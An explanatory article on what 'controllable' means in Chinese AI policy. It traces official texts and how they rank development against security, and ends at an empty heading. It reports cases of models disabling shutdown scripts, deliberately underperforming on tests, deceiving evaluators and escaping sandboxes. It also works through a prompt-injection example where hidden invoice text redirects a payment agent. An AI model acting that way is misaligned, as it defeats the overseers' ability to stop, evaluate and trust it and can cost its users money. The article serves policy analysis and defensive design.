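# Controllability as a goal of Chinese AI policy, and its conflicts with capability and security

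## What does "controllable" mean in Chinese AI policy?

"Controllable" (可控, *kekong*) is one of the longest-running terms in China's official writing on artificial intelligence. Who can exercise that control depends on the document. The term usually appears in the phrase "secure and controllable" (安全可控, *anquan kekong*), which officials applied to IT products before they applied it to AI. The same officials want Chinese AI to be powerful, widely used and safe from foreign pressure, so the phrase appears both in plans to speed up AI development and in rules that restrict it.

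In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and "always under human control", according to the official English version (*Full text*, 2026). Such language sometimes expresses the concern a Western reader would associate with AI safety research, that people might lose control of a capable system. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, points out that "control" in Chinese AI policy may also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) writes that officials in the 2010s meant a vague sovereign control over the chips, software and models that make up AI, that in the early 2020s they began to write about humans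 losing control, and that they now also apply the word to industrial machinery.

### Control over the system, over supply and over spread

These lists overlap but don't quite match. Nearly all the cases fall into three groups, based on who is supposed to have control and over what.

Control over the system means that people can direct an AI, correct it and stop it. For example, a phone owner might ask an assistant to book a flight, see that it is about to buy the wrong ticket, and press stop. If the assistant stops, the owner has control. This assistant is an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with software tools. Its language model reads the goal, chooses an action such as opening an app, reads the result and chooses again, and at each step the agent could do something that nobody approved. A Chinese industrial-internet research institute warned in November 2026 of agents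 that find and use higher-level credentials without asking the user, leave no record of approval and may go on to delete data, according to Eastmoney's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (2026), a reprint of a state-media article. The industry ministry had just extended the access rules for phones and other devices to the agents pre-installed on them.

Controllability also covers stranger cases. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), voluntary guidance on AI risks from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), cites industry reports of models that were told to shut down but rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept running. Other models recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse. The committee concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on whether people can interrupt a model and whether safety tests of it are meaningful.

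Control over supply is China's control, as a country, over what its AI is made from. A data centre that can run without American chips has it. Chips matter so much because of training compute, the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication, say. Engineers estimate the total for a standard language model as roughly

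training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. A cluster of chips that sustains 10¹⁹ operations a second finishes that in a week; a cluster a tenth as fast needs ten weeks. More training compute generally yields a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, which makes it a convenient threshold for regulators. It also means that whoever can withhold chips can slow a rival down. TC260 lists this among the risks of AI itself, blaming "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services.

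Control over spread is the state's control over what models output and where they circulate. In China, a company must complete a registration and safety review, called a filing (备案), before it opens a generative AI service to the public, and the authorities can remove products afterwards. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the authorities removed more than 3,500 AI products, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

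The spread of a model is hardest to control when its weights are open. A model's weights are the parameters it ends up with after training, and in practice they are the model. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can refuse a customer or withdraw the service. If it publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, alter it and use it for any purpose, including cyberattacks (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The most capable models, however, may need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Chinese officials usually speak of "open source", which strictly implies more than published weights, but when they apply the term to today's models they mean open weights.

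Official language that sounds like it is about runaway AI can mainly concern other risks. In his speech, Xi called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", which could describe precautions against runaway AI. Sheehan cautions against reading it that way too quickly, because China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with content risks, and otherwise with data, cybersecurity and tampering with models.

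### The Chinese terms and their translation

"Independent and controllable" (自主可控, *zizhu kekong*) is the simplest of the related phrases because it concerns only supply. It describes technology that China can make, maintain and replace without foreign permission. A Chinese chip would qualify even if the AI agent running on it ignored its user's instructions.

"Loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) is a looser, everyday term that Chinese speakers also use for a skidding car. Xi ended the Shanghai speech with a call to keep refining measures against it. Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, considers this Xi's first known mention of the danger specifically in relation to AI. The concern already existed below the top leadership. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) had found it growing in a standards roadmap the year before, alongside concern about the abuse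 of open-source models.

Officials fear losing control of different things. In the 2026 framework, TC260 applies *shikong* both to agents that misbehave and to a single robot that goes astray in a warehouse fleet. The framework's preface raises the larger possibility that self-improving models could put AI as a whole beyond human prediction and control. Arcesati adds another reading from an essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech, in which human control includes preserving human judgement and power in an age of AI. A rogue superintelligence would count as *shikong* under any of these readings, but so would many other things.

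The word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", causes the most trouble in translation. Xi asked the Shanghai audience 当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？ The official English translation is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?" A second translation, edited by the newsletter Sinocism and titled *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance System*, has "how is safety to be guaranteed?" The Chinese sentence allows both readings, but "security" suggests an adversary, such as a hacker who tampers with the algorithm, while "safety" suggests an accident, such as a medical system recommending the wrong dose.

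Official English translations differ on whether *anquan* means "security" or "safety". One renders Xi's *anquan kekong* as "secure and controllable", while Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) uses "safety and controllability" for the same principle. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) notes that when Xi speaks of *anquan*, the term covers national security, the proper working of the technology and the protection of its users. A Chinese official can therefore use the same word for faulty software and foreign threats.

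### Capability and security

Chinese AI policy has two other goals besides control. One is capability, which official texts call "development". The aim is for Chinese AI to be powerful, competitive and used everywhere. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with an industry worth a trillion yuan (about 150 billion dollars). In 2025 it launched the "AI+" initiative, which aims to put AI into most parts of the economy and create an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. Xi told the Shanghai conference that the "core smart economy industries" had already reached at least a trillion yuan, though that category may be broader than the one in the 2017 plan.

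The other goal is security, which includes domestic, national and supply security. Domestic security means social order and the party's hold on public debate. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, judged that controlling information was the overriding aim of China's early AI rules, though the rules also protected delivery workers from punishing schedules and shoppers from price discrimination. National security means defence against foreign states and other attackers, including those who use AI. Supply security means that no foreign government can halt Chinese AI by withholding parts, so it depends on control over supply. Some Chinese experts use the term "security" more broadly. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, whom China Daily quotes on TC260's framework, includes humanity's long-term survival with national security and social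 stability among the things to protect.

Officials join security and control in one phrase because each usually serves the other. An agent that its operator cannot stop is dangerous, and a chip supply that Washington can cut off is a weakness in any dispute. But one can exist without the other. TC260 complains that the maker of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit and users cannot adjust. It also complains that people can strip the safeguards out of open models, and that nobody can send a repair to every copy. A Chinese company that rents a closed foreign model may get good protection against misuse, but it has no say in whether the service continues. If the company downloads an open-weight model instead, it can keep the model running whatever happens abroad, but criminals can also download and run the same model.

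Similarly, a Chinese-made chip strengthens control over supply but may still contain a flaw that lets an intruder steal a model's weights. TC260 treats such flaws and a supply cut-off as separate risks. Even a stop button can be used by an intruder who hijacks the operator's credentials.

### The state bodies

No single agency is in charge of controllability, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) comes closest. Its core job is to control online content, so it was the natural author of the first binding rules on algorithms and generative AI. It also runs the filing system. TC260 writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance, and companies take part. Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Xiaomi and Ant Group helped write a draft TC260 guide on the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南——人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026).

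Two ministries are more aligned with the capability goal: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees industrial and commercial uses of AI, and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), which oversees research. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that both generally lean towards lighter rules, while the CAC favours stricter ones. Rules tend to tighten after a public backlash against some use of AI, and to loosen in response to foreign competition or a weak economy.

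The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning body, also houses the office that reviews foreign investments for national security risks. In spring 2026 that office blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a firm that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to the policy note *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) handles trade and, with MOST, runs the export catalogue, which lists technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The 2023 edition already restricts some AI techniques, including speech synthesis and personalised content recommendation. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service and hunts foreign spies, so its concerns about AI are leaks, espionage and foreign influence.

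These bodies often sign documents jointly. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT jointly issued the May 2026 guidelines on agents, which reflect their different priorities. In Sinocism's translation, safety and controllability are "bottom-line requirements", and the agencies want tools to detect, intervene in and block an agent's improper behaviour. They also want better foundation models and faster adoption.

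### Which documents bind

China has no general AI law, although the State Council's legislative plan for 2026 calls for faster work on legislation. Its AI policy is set out in texts whose legal force varies widely, and the word "controllable" appears at every level. The table lists these texts from most to least binding.

| Kind of document | Issued by | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, with provisions on AI since January 2026 |
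| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding, subordinate to law | Regulation on Network Data Security Management |
| Ministry rule | CAC or a ministry, often several jointly | Binding, with penalties | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory standard | National standards authorities | Binding on technical points | Labelling methods for AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule or a regulator requires it | Basic security requirements for generative AI services |
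| Framework or practice guide | TC260 | Voluntary guidance | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| Plan, "opinions" or guidelines | State Council or ministries | Steers officials; sets no penalties for companies | 2017 AI plan; 2026 guidelines on agents |
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping | None | Shanghai speech of July 2026 |

A draft of any of these is not binding until the issuing body adopts it, and the final text can differ a good deal. The CAC's April 2023 draft rule on generative AI required training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard that no language model could meet. The version it adopted that July was significantly less restrictive, as Sheehan noted.

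Policy documents rank differently by political weight than by legal force. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the State Council's strategic plans "wish lists", yet ministries take their tasks from them. A speech by Xi does not legally bind companies, but officials will not adopt a policy that openly contradicts it, and Sheehan observes that people across the system quote Xi's words to win regulatory fights and research grants. TC260 did something similar within two months of Xi's speech, when it released its new framework in September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) gave the framework's guiding principle as strengthening risk awareness and ensuring that AI is secure and controllable, which is the second of the speech's four points.

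## How do Chinese state documents rank control, security and development?

Chinese officials mostly avoid ranking these goals in writing. Their standard formula is "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重), and they usually mention controllability alongside security. But the wording around the formula sometimes seems to put one goal first. TC260's 2026 framework commits to equal emphasis and, in the same sentence, makes innovation the "first priority". Control has also become more prominent. In 2017 it appeared as a caution in a growth plan, and by July 2026 it was one of the four main points of a speech by Xi.

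### Where "equal emphasis" comes from

The idea goes back to April 2014, when Xi told the first meeting of the party's National Security Commission that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development", in Webster's translation. The speech introduced a broad idea of national security, ranging from territory and the armed forces to culture and information, and was not about AI. Xi added that a rich country can build a strong army and a strong army can defend the country.

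Xi's statement treats security and development as dependent on each other, so it rules out neglecting either. It would be hard to quote in support of banning new models or releasing them without any checks, but it gives no guidance on the cases in between. Suppose a safety test would delay a model by two months but might catch a dangerous flaw. An official who wants the test can correctly quote Xi as saying that security is a precondition of development, and a colleague who wants the launch can correctly quote him as saying that development is the foundation of security.

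The phrase "equal emphasis" turned the idea into an instruction, and by 2023 it appeared in binding AI rules. Webster points to the interim measures on generative AI, which commit the state to equal emphasis on development and security. That clause guides the regulators who apply the measures, but it sets no specific requirement for companies.

Officials also use a looser verb, 统筹 (*tongchou*), which means to coordinate or plan together. An official who "coordinates" development and security has to consider both but need not give them equal weight. Li Mingzheng, a vice-minister of justice, told a conference in November 2025 that the two must advance in a coordinated way and that the law should set precise "red lines" for AI, according to China Daily.

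### The texts from 2017 to 2023

The State Council's 2017 AI plan treats control as a condition attached to growth. Its four basic principles cover technological leadership, systematic planning, the role of the market, and "open source and openness", and none concerns safety. The sentence on control comes earlier, in a survey of China's situation. It requires the country to take the risks seriously while developing AI vigorously, and to ensure "safe, reliable and controllable" development, but the plan does not specify who should control what.

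The plan's targets are also more specific about development than about control. It set a target of 400 billion yuan for the value of the core AI industry by 2025, which Sheehan compares with the trillion yuan Xi now claims. The plan also aimed for China to be able to assess and manage AI safety by 2025, but it set no measure of success.

In 2019, an expert committee under MOST gave "controllable" a clearer meaning when it published eight governance principles for "responsible AI". Under the fifth, "secure and controllable", the committee wanted AI systems to become more transparent, explainable and reliable, and eventually open to audit, supervision and tracing. Here control means control over the AI system itself, in terms specific enough for engineers to begin designing for it. The principles were not binding, however, and the committee presented them as a way to help AI develop healthily.

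Two years later, the same committee's ethical norms required AI to remain under human control at all times. Sheehan believes these norms were the first to use what is now the standard wording (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). In October 2023, Xi personally backed it in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other governments.

The Initiative combined that wording with the equal-emphasis formula. It also encouraged open-source AI and criticised countries for "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It thus treated control over AI systems as a duty for every country and control over supply as a grievance. The criticism did not name the United States but was plainly aimed at it, since it had restricted chip sales to China a year earlier.

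### Self-reliance in 2025 and the new Five-Year Plan

Xi put supply first when he spoke to a domestic audience. On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told members that to win superiority in AI, China had to master core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software, and build an "independent and controllable" system from them. The phrase concerns supply, though Georgetown University's English translation, "autonomously controllable", could suggest a machine that steers itself.

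Control over supply was therefore part of the growth programme. Xi addressed risk separately, after data, industry, funding and talent. He called for faster work on laws, for systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. Xinhua published only a summary, so its order may not be exactly Xi's. Still, the summary uses "controllable" in two senses a few paragraphs apart, and a company could satisfy one while failing the other.

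The 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, puts more emphasis on supply. In the main text of its three chapters on computing, AI and data, the word "controllable" occurs once, in a call for an independent and controllable "ecosystem" of hardware and software. Elsewhere, the plan uses the same phrase for industrial supply chains and for a system of cross-border payments in yuan. In each case, a foreign government could otherwise cut China off.

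The plan also covers control over AI systems and their spread, though it uses other terms. It calls for stronger systems for filing algorithms and assessing their safety, and for risk management throughout an AI system's life. It also calls for China to seize the "commanding heights" of industrial AI and explore paths to general-purpose AI. It describes the overall task as coordinating the promotion of development with regulation.

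For the economy as a whole, the plan keeps "economic construction", a party phrase from the reform era, at the centre. It then lists six principles, starting with party leadership and ending with the coordination of development and security. The last principle includes an instruction to consolidate security through development and pursue development in security. The plan gives figures for some kinds of security, including annual capacity to produce about 725 million tonnes of grain. The chapters on AI have no comparable figure for safety or control.

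Local governments have to turn such language into programmes, and their targets show what is easiest to measure. Chongqing's AI plan, issued two weeks after Xi's Shanghai speech, uses six phrases to describe the AI system the city wants, from "innovation-driven" to "secure and controllable". By 2030 the city wants core industries worth more than 250 billion yuan and over 90 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents. It wants its safety governance system to be "basically" sound by then.

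### The Shanghai speech

Xi had begun to sound more worried before the July 2026 conference. At a Politburo session in January, he warned about losing control over future technologies in general, as Arcesati notes in the DigiChina forum. On 8 July, he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) treats this remark as an escalation in tone.

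In his Shanghai speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), Xi offers four points to all countries. In the first, on openness and growth, he asks them to encourage open source so that AI can benefit every industry. In the second, he asks them to be more aware of risk and ensure that AI is secure and controllable. He means controllable by humans, because he goes on to call AI a "trusted tool" that must always stay under human control. Xi does not explain what a government should do if releasing a model serves the goal of openness but makes the model harder to control.

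The same passage on control ends with Xi asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Sheehan reads as a criticism of the United States. So Xi wants more precautions against AI itself and fewer restrictions by one state on another, and the term *anquan* covers both.

Xi returns to the old formula when he describes China's own record. The Chinese text has "equal emphasis on development and security", but the official English reads "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", so an English reader would not learn that Xi had put two goals on the same level. Sheehan flags the standard formula in an annotation but accidentally renders it as equal emphasis on "safety and security". After the formula, Xi compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily.

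In the Chinese version of the ending, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely regulators must judge how far to go and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. The official English version simply lists these as things to do while AI is advancing quickly. The Chinese wording suggests that precautions should grow with capability, which is closer to a rule than anything in the equal-emphasis formula. It is still open to interpretation, since a precise judgement could also mean avoiding rules that are too strict.

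Xi introduces that ending with an old saying that the wise adapt to changing times. Sheehan tentatively interprets this as a hint that current policy, including support for open source, could change if the technology does. He would also have expected a stronger endorsement of open source if China were fully committed to it, because open models are its best selling point abroad. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina forum, concludes that Xi is not ready to abandon open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai argues for both open source and equal emphasis, without suggesting that one might limit the other.

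### "First priority" in the 2026 framework

TC260's framework, which followed in September, contains the most puzzling sentence on the ranking. In it, the committee gives equal emphasis to development and security, calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and calls preventing AI risks the "starting point and end goal" (出发点和落脚点). Read literally, this gives no consistent ranking, because the two goals are equal but each also comes first.

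Some of this is stock language. Party leaders have called development their "first priority" in governing since 2002, and TC260 used nearly the same sentence in the first edition of its framework in 2024. The wording therefore cannot be a response to Xi's speech or reflect a decision in 2026 to favour growth. It still shows that a committee responsible for security is willing to affirm growth as the main task.

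The principles that follow support both development and security. TC260 wants regulators to leave room for mistakes, for instance by letting companies try new products under supervision, and it justifies timely action against risk partly as a way to support innovation. But it also wants prompt measures against serious harms, and work towards shared rules on catastrophic risks. Its last principle is about preventing loss of control, especially over agents. Here TC260 repeats word for word Xi's sentence on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, including the aim of keeping AI "always" under human control.

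The table sets the seven texts side by side.

| Text | Main sense of "control" | Place beside growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 AI plan | Unspecified | A condition within a growth plan |
| 2019 governance principles | People over AI systems | Fifth of eight principles for healthy development |
| 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | People over AI systems | Equal emphasis |
| April 2025 Politburo session | China over chips and software; separately, control of AI risks | Supply is part of growth; risk comes later |
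| 15th Five-Year Plan | China over hardware and software | Economy at the centre, security "coordinated" with development |
| July 2026 Shanghai speech | People over AI | Second of four points; equal emphasis in China's own policy |
| September 2026 framework | People over AI, especially agents | Equal emphasis, with innovation the "first priority" |

### Is there a ranking?

Chinese state documents do not consistently rank control, security and development. Some evidence suggests that development comes first. The Five-Year Plan puts the economy at the centre, TC260 gives innovation priority, and officials set numerical targets for industry and adoption but not for control. Other evidence favours security and control. Xi called security a precondition of development and wants human control "always", and TC260 begins and ends with risk. The documents do not rank the goals equally either, because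 TC260 gives innovation priority even though it describes development and security as equal.

The order of a list is weak evidence of priority. Security comes last among the Five-Year Plan's principles. TC260 also puts loss of control last among its principles, yet in its preface the committee treats the possibility that AI could advance beyond human control as its most far-reaching concern. A change in order over time is stronger evidence. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a risk consultancy, writes in the DigiChina forum that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks or mention it in passing, and that Xi now gives it a prominent place. Lu links the shift to Chinese models approaching the frontier, and is unsure whether action will follow.

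Most of the wording fits a ranking in which growth is the goal and security limits how it is pursued. The Five-Year Plan, Xi's speech and TC260's framework all use the word "bottom line" (底线) for security, which suggests such a limit. Innovation can then be the first priority without overriding safety. But none of these texts defines the limit. TC260's list of harms that call for action runs from violations of people's legal rights to threats to human survival. An official could use the list to stop almost any model, or decide that a given model does not call for action.

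Webster's reading fits this gap best. He argues that the government knows the goals can conflict, insists on both, and has not yet decided how to balance them. This would explain why the formula has persisted across such different texts, since agencies that disagree about a particular rule can all sign a document that contains the formula. Webster does not claim that the agencies agreed to keep the wording vague, and the texts alone cannot show whether the ambiguity is deliberate or unresolved.

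A more optimistic view is that no ranking is needed because the goals support each other. Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, calls this "two hands, both strong" and praises China for writing rules while the industry grows. But Yao also warns that innovation can move faster than governance and that poor governance can stifle innovation. Officials trying to avoid both dangers still need to decide how much of one to risk to reduce the other.

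The main objection to Webster is that officials may have a ranking that they do not write down. The government could have stopped Chinese companies from publishing the weights of recent models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, but it did not, and Webster infers that officials found the risk acceptable. That decision could reflect an unwritten ranking, but it does not show what officials would do about a more dangerous model, and the written formula would allow them to either permit or block its release.

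### Does "control" mean party control?

"Control" in these texts can also be read as mainly control by the Communist Party, and there is some support for this. In the 2014 speech behind the formula, Xi called political security the root of national security, and political security means above all the party's hold on power. Arcesati includes political control among the word's meanings. Sheehan does not reduce the term to party control, and the early, sovereign sense he describes is control by the state.

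The wording also counts against treating party control as the main meaning. The standard phrase refers to control by 人类, humankind. The 2019 committee's demands for explainable and auditable systems would make sense in any country. So would TC260's concern about models that disable their own shutdown scripts, which would be a problem for a factory owner as well as the party. A chip supply is "independent and controllable" when China can maintain it, even if private companies make the chips. The party-control interpretation is most plausible for control over spread, because TC260 lists illegal output among the risks and the authorities decide what is illegal.

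The party's main role is to settle conflicts between control, security and development. The Five-Year Plan's first principle requires party leadership in every part of economic and social development. An engineer may control an AI agent, and a Chinese manufacturer a chip supply, but the party leadership has the final say on how much risk to accept in exchange for growth.

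## What does China require for an AI system to stay under human control?

Chinese authorities want people to be able to decide whether to use an AI system, see what it is doing, overrule it and stop it. They set out most of these requirements in ethical norms, frameworks and guidelines, which carry no penalties of their own. Binding rules deal with human control less directly, mainly through ethics review during development and lawsuits after something goes wrong.

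### The rights to refuse, leave and stop

The ethical norms that MOST's expert committee issued in September 2021 are an early and unusually concrete statement of what human control requires. Under the principle of controllability and trustworthiness, people have the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to leave an interaction with AI or halt an AI system at any time. Asia Growth Partners' *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* lists this principle as one of six core principles for people who manage, develop, supply and use AI.

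Each right requires the company that runs the system to provide something different. If a bank customer refuses an AI loan assessment, the bank needs an employee who can assess the loan instead. If a user wants to leave a conversation, the company needs to provide a working way to exit. The right to halt a system is harder to assign. The committee gave it to humans in general, but a chatbot user should not be able to shut down a model that a million other people are using. A practical reading is that users can stop their own tasks and the operator can stop the whole system.

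The law firm Morrison Foerster lists the norms as non-mandatory guidance, so a user who cannot find how to exit an AI system would have to base a complaint on another law.

### Controllability as an engineering property

Engineers define controllability more narrowly. In ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, it is the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. China's counterpart, the recommended national standard GB/T 41867, also from 2022, treats the term in much the same way. By this definition, a system that makes bad decisions is still controllable if someone can intervene.

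That someone need not be a person. The same international standard, as quoted in Yang Qiongqian's slides on agent security, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals. A monitoring program that cuts off a misbehaving model could therefore make the model controllable even when no person is supervising it. Under the stricter 2021 norms, AI should remain under human control at all times. A company could still use the monitoring program, but a person would have to be able to overrule it.

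ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, deals with how control passes between a machine and a human. It covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how the system moves from one state to another, what a transfer of control costs, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to test all this. Time is one of the costs. As a simplified condition, a human takeover prevents harm only if

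time to notice + time to decide + time to take over < time until harm.

A stop button on an AI agent can fail if the person responsible has too little time to use it. Suppose a self-driving car travelling at 30 metres a second hands control to the driver 100 metres before an obstacle. The driver has about 3.3 seconds to respond. If the driver was reading and needs six seconds, the handover comes too late, even though the car has a working brake and a person in the seat.

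### Loss of control in TC260's three frameworks

TC260 has published a new edition of its safety framework every September since 2024, and its account of humans losing control of AI has become less speculative each time. In the first edition, the committee said it could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

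In the 2025 edition, TC260 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, as well as a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats this edition as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

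In the preface to the third edition, TC260 warns about self-improving AI, a trend it believes has already begun. But it asks only for "attention and vigilance" and does not name a level of self-improvement at which a developer should stop.

TC260's list of risks inherent in models includes taking system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and refusing users' instructions. It cites models that have disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately done poorly on tests, and broken out of test environments into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 does not name the models, but some recent cases are public. The Straits Times reports that escaped OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a testing sandbox run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

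TC260 describes agents that break a rule while pursuing a legitimate task and end up attacking another system. An agent can do this without being self-aware or wanting power. The third edition's principle on preventing loss of control therefore begins with agents, though it also calls for precautions against people who misuse AI.

### How TC260 grades risks and treats agents

TC260 grades an AI system's risk by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and matches the precautions to the grade. A model that summarises one person's email would rank low on all three, but the same model would rank higher if a hospital chain used it to adjust medication for thousands of patients.

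The grading principles, which form the first appendix to the 2026 framework, date from the second edition, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. A separate draft standard shows how grading could work. According to China Briefing's *China's draft standard on AI application security classification*, an assessor would first classify an application by its setting, task and capabilities, including its autonomy. The assessor would then judge the likelihood and severity of harm and choose one of five levels, from "low" to "extraordinarily major". The strictest applicable result decides the overall level. An application rated "general" on one count and "major" on another would be rated "major" overall, so a developer could not offset a dangerous feature with several harmless ones.

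The second appendix, a risk management framework for agents, is the longest, at nine pages in the Chinese text. In the body of the document, TC260 sorts the risks of agents into four groups:

- Identity and permissions: someone steals the agent's credentials, or the agent has more access than its task needs.
- Reasoning and planning: the agent misunderstands the request, drifts from it or starts serving an attacker's goal.
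- Tools: an attacker tampers with a plug-in or with the data that it returns.
- Memory: the agent stores something false or secret and uses or leaks it later.

A stop button mainly helps with the second and third groups, and only if somebody notices in time. The company has to fix excessive access before the agent starts.

The framework's third appendix contains basic criteria for trustworthy AI. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, traces these criteria to the framework's 2025 edition. In the opening principles, TC260 describes the aim as AI that is safe, reliable, fair and transparent. Transparency matters for control because a person who cannot see what a system is doing has no good basis for interrupting it. TC260 also warns that opaque reasoning makes errors hard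 to predict, trace and correct quickly.

### What the agent guidelines leave to the user

In their May 2026 guidelines on agents, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions, The Straits Times reports. The agencies list "operational loss of control" among the security risks. Users should also be able to see what the agent does, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*.

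According to a summary by the news site AlgeriaTech, the guidelines distinguish between decisions that only the user may make, decisions that the agent may make with the user's authorisation, and decisions that the agent may make by itself. This is more practical than requiring human control in general, because nobody would use an agent that asked permission to open each email. But it leaves open who assigns decisions to these categories, and a provider that wants a smooth product has a reason to let the agent make most of them by itself. It is also unclear what "final" means, since a user can still have the final say over a calendar entry by cancelling it afterwards, but the last chance to stop a bank transfer may come before the money leaves.

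The three agencies want tools for recovering from improper behaviour as well as for blocking it. If an agent deletes half of a customer database, stopping it prevents further damage, but the company still needs a backup to restore the lost records.

In Sinocism's translation of the guidelines, the agencies "support the formulation of mandatory standards" for healthcare, transport, media and public security. A company would be bound once the authorities adopted such a standard or a ministry issued a rule. Press summaries make the guidelines sound stricter than they are. AlgeriaTech writes that they require filing, pre-deployment testing and the ability to recall agents in fields such as healthcare and finance, and City News Service also reports filing and recall duties for high-risk sectors.

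### An example: an office agent with email and payments

Suppose a small company gives an agent access to its accounts inbox and its bank account. Every month, an employee asks the agent to pay the suppliers. The table sorts the decisions in this job into the three kinds. The sorting and the 5,000-yuan limit are illustrative, not official.

| Action | Who decides | Approval | What the log should show |
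|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices, draft replies | Agent | None, within folders the employee has opened to it | Files read, drafts written |
| Email a known supplier | Agent, with authorisation | Standing permission, which the employee can withdraw | Recipient, text, permission used |
| Pay a known account up to 5,000 yuan | Agent, with authorisation | Standing permission with a limit | Invoice, amount, account, credential used |
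| Pay more, or pay a new account | Employee | Every time | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed them |
| Raise the limit or widen access | Administrator | Every time; the agent cannot do it | Every change and every attempt |

Suppose a criminal sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. The agent treats this as an instruction and prepares a payment of 4,000 yuan to the criminal's account. This is goal hijacking, one of the planning risks on TC260's list. A rule based only on size would allow the payment because it is under the limit. The rule on new accounts stops it, provided that the payment software enforces the rule and the employee checks the change with the supplier. If the rule exists only as an instruction to the model, the hidden text might cause the model to ignore it.

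Several people should be able to stop the agent. The employee can cancel the task, the administrator can withdraw the agent's credentials, the provider can suspend the service and the bank can freeze payments. Withdrawing credentials is more reliable than telling the model to stop, since it works even if the model ignores instructions. Whoever steps in then needs the log. If the agent has paid 17 of 40 invoices, the employee must know which 17 before paying the rest by hand.

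The speed of the agent determines how much the stop button is worth. If it makes one payment every two seconds and the employee needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and stop it, ten payments go out in the meantime. With a limit of 5,000 yuan each, the company could lose

0.5 payments per second × 20 seconds × 5,000 yuan = 50,000 yuan.

If the bank holds every payment for a minute before sending it, the employee can cancel all ten. Such a delay may improve human control more than a better stop button would, and it costs the company very little.

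Companies designing such a system can consult more detailed documents, such as the China Software Industry Association's (2025) group standard on the safety of agents' actions, *智能体行为安全要求*. The standard took effect in October 2025 and, like other group standards, is voluntary.

### What is binding?

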